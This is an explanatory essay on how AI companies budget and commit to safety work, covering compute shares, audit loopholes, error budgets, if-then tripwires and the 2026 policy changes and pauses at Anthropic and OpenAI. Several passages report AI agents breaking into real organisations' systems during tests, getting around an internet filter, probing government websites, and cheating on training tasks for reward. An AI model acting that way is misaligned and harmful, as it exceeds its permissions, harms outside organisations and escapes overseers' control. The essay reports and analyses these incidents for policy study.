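Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a player doubles the computing it uses for safety work and for improving the system's abilities. If *θ* is 2, the odds of safety fall by 29%, because the new abilities create problems faster than the extra safety work solves them. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. So when the players are identical, making computing more expensive for everyone reduces the danger only if *θ* is above *α/β*, which is 1 in this example.

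Jensen and colleagues then let the players disagree about *A*. A player who thinks *A* is high believes safety is easy and needs little spending. In their example, the true value is 10. One player knows this, and the other thinks it is higher. They ask which player an outsider should help by halving the price that player pays for computing.

In the model, helping the player who takes safety more seriously is better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other player's belief is far enough from the truth. When the disagreement is modest, helping the more careful player often makes a disaster more likely. If every contestant can cause one, even a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that helping the careful player is better. Jensen and colleagues find a similar pattern when players disagree about how bad a disaster would be. They explain that the reckless player cuts its safety spending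 to keep up, and the careful player may not be able to make up for that.

A very large subsidy to one player works in the model because it puts that player so far ahead that the others can't compete, and the leader can then be safe without losing the race. This assumes that performance is valuable only for winning. A company that also wanted a more capable system for its own sake might keep trying to improve performance even with a secure lead.

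Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove them in general. Players in the model also know one another's beliefs exactly, unlike real competitors. Still, the results are a warning to a pessimist like Bob who wants to help the more careful of two similar companies by giving it cheap computing. Asking the company to use his gift only for safety work might not help. If it had already planned to spend $5 million on safety, it could accept $2 million from Bob and move $2 million of its own safety money to performance.

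### Budgets fixed as a share

In a 2024 Science paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A fixed share is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on how likely harm is. Safety spending also rises automatically when a company spends more on making its systems powerful.

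Whether the safety budget should rise in proportion to the research budget depends on how the danger and the cost of reducing it change. Suppose the company in the plant example has a research budget of $10 million. A third of that is $3.3 million, close to the $3.2 million that Ann thinks best. If the research budget grows to $100 million, a third of it is $33 million. If the expected loss and the cost of halving the risk have also grown tenfold, the best safety budget is $32 million, so a one-third share still works. If only the expected loss has grown tenfold, the best budget is $7.8 million. If neither has changed, it is still $3.2 million. A constant share therefore makes sense if each generation of systems is more dangerous and also needs proportionately more work to make safe.

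Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes AI systems more powerful). Among the constant shares tested, the laboratory loses little by committing to one before it knows how well safety work will turn out, unless that work also advances capability. In the central case, the computing that safety research takes from customers should be largest early on, relative to how much customers use.

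Gan's results also suggest that people can agree on where the computing for safety work should come from while disagreeing about the danger. Suppose one person thinks development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 25%. In the model, early safety work using computing taken from customers lowers the risk to 51% for the first person and 14% for the second. For both, this is within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also takes computing from capability research. The condition for choosing one source over the other is also the same for both people. However, these are simulations of a single model, and they assume a particular return on safety research.

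### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to its Superalignment team over four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Less than a year later, both its leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for specialised chips, even though the team never came close to using 20%. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

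The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz quotes, said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. The difference is larger than it looks, because the promise covered only computing OpenAI had already secured. Suppose the company had 100 units in 2023, gave the team 5 units a year, and doubled its computing every year. The team's share would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth, and OpenAI could still say it had kept its promise.

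A share of computing power is a poor measure of value when the team gets the worst machines or has to wait for them. Ann and Bob would have had the same problem if Ann had promised to spend 20% of her time on safety without saying which 20%.

### What AI companies spend now

Nobody has a reliable total in dollars for 2025 or 2026. The available figures count people or computing power, and mostly for single companies.

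In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its broad definition included temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward, but it probably missed staff whose public profiles don't describe their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low and declined to supply their own. Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 people, said safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

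Anthropic released figures for computing power that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because computing that advanced both safety and capability to the same degree was counted as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research relies more on people than on computing. The figures are weak evidence about the industry because they cover one week at one company and are self-reported, but they are more than its rivals had provided when Mint asked about staff.

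A company can also shift its budget quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, starting in April 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and stayed for three months, their time alone cost about $19 million. The cost of delaying features belongs in the safety budget too, but outsiders can't estimate it.

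Anthropic began this work before the incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Those incidents happened mostly because of the testing environments that outside companies ran, which Anthropic had overlooked in the new work. A large budget is not enough if the money goes to the wrong danger. Anthropic had spent heavily on protecting its own systems, while a much cheaper check on whether a test was really cut off from the internet could have prevented the access.

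### Why a share is hard to check

Much of the work that makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 units of computing purely for safety, 64 purely for capability, and 30 for work that serves both. If it counts the 30 units as capability, as Anthropic did with its mixed computing, its safety share is 6%. If it counts them as safety, its share is 36%, which satisfies the call for a third to go to safety without any change to its research.

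The reallocation of engineers raises the same question. Better security stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model and also protects the company's most valuable property. Reliability work may prevent an accident, or may only keep paying customers online. A critic could honestly leave most of this work out of the safety budget, and a supporter could include all of it just as honestly.

The total also matters. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how a company might report its use of computing power:

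| Use | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle | 7% |

Even if all the other research were safety work, this company could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of all computing, about 6% of research computing, or 8% of all computing if the checks for misuse count. A pledge that doesn't specify which total the percentage refers to lets the company choose whichever figure sounds best.

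Dean and Larsen propose a strict definition of capability work that includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes the easiest loophole but gives a company no credit for useful safety work with a commercial benefit. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to find and that many cases are borderline.

Under this proposal, each company would record who ran every job, on which chips and for how long, along with the code and data that each research job used. AI systems and people would classify the jobs, an outside auditor would check the results, and the company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. The summary would describe about 30 projects labeled as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing with that label were actually used for capability research, a sample of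 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the sample would include none more than half the time.

Dean and Larsen think that this basic system would not withstand determined cheating. A company could misclassify its work or do some of it on unreported computers. They argue that further checks could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is larger than the 4% for other research in their example. Such an audit could show that a company had cut its capability research from 64% to 20%, but not whether it had doubled a small safety budget.

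Random sampling also relies on a reviewer who can tell what a project is for. During its overhaul in spring 2026, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using to train its models, including tasks on which a model could earn a reward by cheating. Fixing such a task makes the model less likely to cheat in harmful ways and better at the work customers pay for.

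## Can rules agreed in advance end the argument over safety spending?

Ann wants the company to spend $3.2 million on safety, and Bob wants it to spend $7.8 million. They could settle this with a contingent contract, under which the company spends $3.2 million now and adds the other $4.6 million if inspectors find more than 20 serious faults within six months. Ann thinks there is a 5% chance of that, so she expects the clause to cost $230,000, whereas splitting the difference would cost an extra $2.3 million for certain. Bob thinks the chance is 90%, so he expects to get his budget.

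This rule, unlike a pure bet, could also make sense to people who agreed about the danger. If serious faults are a sign of a coming accident, anyone should want to spend more on safety after finding many of them.

One of them will still be disappointed and may try to get out of the agreement. If the inspectors find 21 faults, Ann can argue that one fault wasn't serious, or that the inspectors are biased. She can ask the board to change the rule, or warn that a competitor with no such rule will take the company's customers. How well a rule holds depends on whether people can measure the trigger, who judges it, whether the party it binds can rewrite it, and whether a rival gains when that party complies.

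### Google's error budgets

Google uses a rule like this to settle disputes between two groups of its engineers. Developers want to release new software quickly, because Google judges them largely on speed. Site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, want fewer changes, because Google judges them on reliability. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, such teams disagree about how much to test, how often to release, and how long to try a new version on a few users first. Without a rule, the outcome may depend on which team negotiates better.

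Under the rule, product managers set a reliability target, and the failures it allows are the error budget. A target of 99.9% allows a service to be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers can release new versions while any budget is left. When they have used it up, releases stop until reliability recovers. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) counts failed requests over four weeks, so at the same target a service that receives a million requests may fail 1,000 of them. Urgent repairs and security fixes can go ahead during a freeze.

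The budget gives developers their own reason to be careful. Suppose a hurried release has a one in ten chance of causing a 20-minute outage. Developers can take that risk with 40 minutes of budget left, but with only 5 minutes left, an outage would stop all their releases, so they will want more testing. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that operators no longer try to prevent every outage, because they and the developers both want to use the budget to launch features.

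This works because failures are frequent enough to measure. Suppose the error rate of Thurgood's service doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If failures are independent, it takes on average about 6,000 requests, or four hours of traffic, for the evidence to favour the higher rate by ten to one. Real failures come in bursts, so it may take longer. But if Ann's 1% and Bob's 10% were yearly chances of a disaster at the plant, the evidence would favour Ann that strongly only after 25 years without a disaster.

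The failures also have to be small, because the budget counts them all equally. A budget would not be suitable for explosions at a chemical plant, for example. Google contrasts an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. It would be appropriate to shut down the second completely while engineers fixed it, even if it had budget left.

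For the rule to work, stopping releases must also reduce failures. In Thurgood's example, changes to the software cause about 70% of outages, so a freeze removes the main cause. A freeze would do much less for a service that failed mostly because of power cuts.

Google treats its monitoring system as a neutral source of measurements. Thurgood's policy refers disputes about the budget calculation or what to do next to the chief technology officer. Operators also need real authority to stop a launch, because developers could otherwise ignore the budget.

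Even so, the rule has exceptions. Google Cloud (2018) points out that stopping releases for a month after an outage uses the whole month's budget in one day may be unacceptable in practice, but recommends at least slowing releases drastically. In one of its scenarios, half of a service's requests fail for an hour, and engineers pause new features only if they still can't find the cause after a week. A team that has trouble launching anything may also loosen its target. These exceptions are tolerable because Google loses customers if it is too lenient, and it can tighten the target again next month.

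### Giving out shares of a disaster

*Risk Contracts*, an online post that its writer called a "crackpot idea", extends budgeting to the risk of destroying the world. Each person or AI system starts with a maximum probability of doing so, such as 5 in a trillion, and subtracts the risk of each action. Anyone who creates or directs another agent must give it part of their own budget, after deducting the chance that it will break the contract. People could also trade their budgets, as companies trade carbon emission permits.

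The post works out what this would require if each AI system built the next. Suppose each successor gets half the budget of the system that built it, and one unit of safety work halves the risk from a new system. If a system with no safety work would use up the original budget *b*, its successors receive

*b/2, b/4, b/8, ...*

These shares never add up to more than *b*, however long the chain. But the first successor needs one unit of work, the second needs two, and so on, so *n* successors need *n(n + 1)/2* units in total. That total grows roughly with the square of *n*. Ten successors need 55 units and a hundred need 5,050.

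The cost is high partly because no system can assume that the chain will end. If the designers knew there would be exactly a hundred successors, they could give each a hundredth of the risk budget, and spending about 664 units in total would be enough. Both calculations assume that halving the risk always costs the same, which may not be true when the remaining risk is tiny.

The writer favors such budgets because some people might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world for enormous personal gain. If a thousand people independently took that chance, the world would have only a 37% chance of surviving. The writer suggests giving each living person a budget of 10^−15, which for eight billion people adds up to a total risk of 8 in a million.

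One commenter objected that the scheme subtracts probabilities from a budget when it should multiply the chances of survival. Someone who plays Russian roulette seven times, with a one in six chance of dying each time, uses up seven sixths of a budget of one but still has a 28% chance of living. The writer correctly answered that the difference is negligible when the probabilities are small.

The objection that nobody can measure a risk of 5 in a trillion is harder to answer. The writer thinks an upper limit on the risk is enough, and compares this to rocket design, where engineers calculate failure rates to decide how many spare parts to include. But engineers can test a rocket part many times, and they know what counts as a failure.

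Another commenter argued that when a model puts a price on risk, people take less of the risk it counts and often more of the risk it leaves out. The commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed although its calculations showed little risk. Suppose Ann's contract counts only fires, and she replaces a flammable solvent with a poisonous one. Her measured risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, so she can run the process ten times as often on the same budget. Bob is now safer from fire in each run but exposed to a poison that the contract ignores. This can happen even if Ann is honest, because a process that uses less of her budget will look like an improvement to her.

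The proposal also makes each agent estimate its own risk, and an agent that wants to act has a reason to choose a low figure.

### Tripwires for AI

AI companies have tried rules that don't require anyone to calculate the probability of disaster. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a particular dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

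Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The rule might apply once the model could give a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months a greater than 10% chance of success. The developer would then have to prevent determined users from getting this help and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. Karnofsky thought this could appeal both to people who expected the capability soon and to people who doubted it would ever arrive, since the doubters would expect to pay for little more than testing. The protection against theft might also help with dangers that nobody had thought of.

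Researchers can't ask volunteers to try to make and release a weapon. They can give them a harmless task of similar difficulty, but this is slow and the results may be unclear. For example, if three of 30 volunteers succeed, that result is only about 1.9 times as likely with a true success rate of 10% as with one of 5%. Most tests therefore measure something easier, such as whether a model knows enough biology. A model that fails is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

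Karnofsky expected that voluntary promises would not be enough, and he wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rival was close to building a more capable model.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that the policy required a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the theft of its models and their misuse for weapons, even though it wasn't sure the models had reached the point at which the policy required them. But on 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause.

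In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and newer models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no single company could put in place some of the safeguards that more capable models might need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition".

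Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. Whether a pause makes the world less safe depends on how rivals respond. Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the combined risk 9.75%. If one pauses and cuts its risk to 1%, the combined risk falls unless the other's risk rises above about 8.8%. No one has measured how much a pause would affect a rival.

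The new policy still promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival. If two equally matched companies both adopted this policy, each might wait for evidence that the other was being careful before delaying its own model.

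Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that later versions of the old promise already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. They also explain that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause.

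Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on its own judgement. The old policy required the company to explain how it had controlled the risks of any model that could do all the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that the ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, the ability to double the pace of AI progress.

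### Did Anthropic break a promise?

One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the old policy bound the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast. He argued that a company has not committed itself to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, replied that he had always expected such promises to work by leading to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses in 2024. The critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent but said that Anthropic's employees had described a much stronger commitment.

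In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defends changing the policy by arguing that people should judge each change on its merits. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. If he had expected people to object so strongly to changes, he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy at the start. This is a real drawback of rigid rules, particularly when nobody has tried them before. But if Ann and Bob must debate the merits of their rule whenever the trigger is close, they will be having the argument that the rule was supposed to end.

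An outsider may also find it hard to tell whether a developer that drops a trigger has learned something or is making excuses. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not require them. That may have been right, but if developers conclude that each trigger was too cautious once they reach it, the pessimist never gets the precautions he expected. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, several things that people in 2020 would have chosen as reasons to pause, such as appearing to deceive its users.

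The change may also have made other promises less believable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund, who were less critical, had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought it was better for the company to admit it wouldn't than to leave a promise in place that it wouldn't follow.

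They also welcomed the regular risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic's new policy introduced, but noted that the company still largely evaluates its own work. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months early, the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. That is evidence of effort, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

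### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of dropping its promise, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, and so did OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This pause was the closest to an if-then commitment, because "critical" is a level in OpenAI's safety framework.

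Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After finding that its models had broken into real organisations' computers, Anthropic stopped hacking tests by outside companies and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

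In September OpenAI announced a wider pause in the training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders could not be sure what had caused the pause or predict what would end it, even though a break-in is easier to recognise than a dangerous capability.

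Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, until January 2027, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had thus chosen a long pause for itself nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. In April, it had added a reminder to its policy that it remained free to do this.

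Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The wait starts when training ends, so nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is. If the company trained three such models a year, it would go without their help with research for a total of 42 days. An outsider with access to the dates could check whether the company had complied. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish proposals for wider policies on the speed of AI research.

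Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Investors may have thought the pause would do the company little harm, or they may have been reacting to something else. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. He hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, a process he calls a race to the top.

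thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and adds that a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, the fear of falling behind is a weaker reason for refusing to pause.

### Finding a judge

The rules differ in how well they would survive a disappointed party looking for a way out.

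| Rule | Can people measure the trigger? | Who judges it? | Can the bound party rewrite it? | Does a rival gain from compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's error budget | Yes, often within hours | A monitoring system, then a senior manager | Yes, by loosening the target | A little, but poor reliability also helps rivals |
| Risk contract | No | The agent taking the risk | Not if its designers succeed | Yes, unless everybody takes part |
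| Anthropic's promise until February 2026 | Only when a model is clearly below it | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause |
| Anthropic's promises to delay since then | Only with good evidence about rivals | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Yes, with its board's approval | Less, because they apply only when rivals are behind or careful |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, from the dates | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, by up to 14 days for each model |

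Google can rewrite its rule as easily as Anthropic can rewrite its own, but Google's engineers have reason to follow theirs. They all work for one company, which suffers if either group gets its way too often, and a manager can overrule both groups. Competing AI companies have no manager above them, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside them.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also promise a minimum amount of staff or money for its safety goals. People could check whether the company kept this promise without deciding whether a model was dangerous.

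A deposit would make a rule more expensive to rewrite. As with Ann's promise to install the safeguard, the deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, even allowing for the chance of escaping detection. The judge would have to be independent, and the company would have to be unable to cancel the deposit along with the rule. But a rival that had made no deposit would still gain from the delay.

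A regulator could bind the rivals too, at least in its own country. In November Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outside organisations, much as Karnofsky had hoped in 2024. Such testing would take the judgement away from the company that wants to release the model. The regulator would still have to decide what to do when three out of 30 volunteers succeed.
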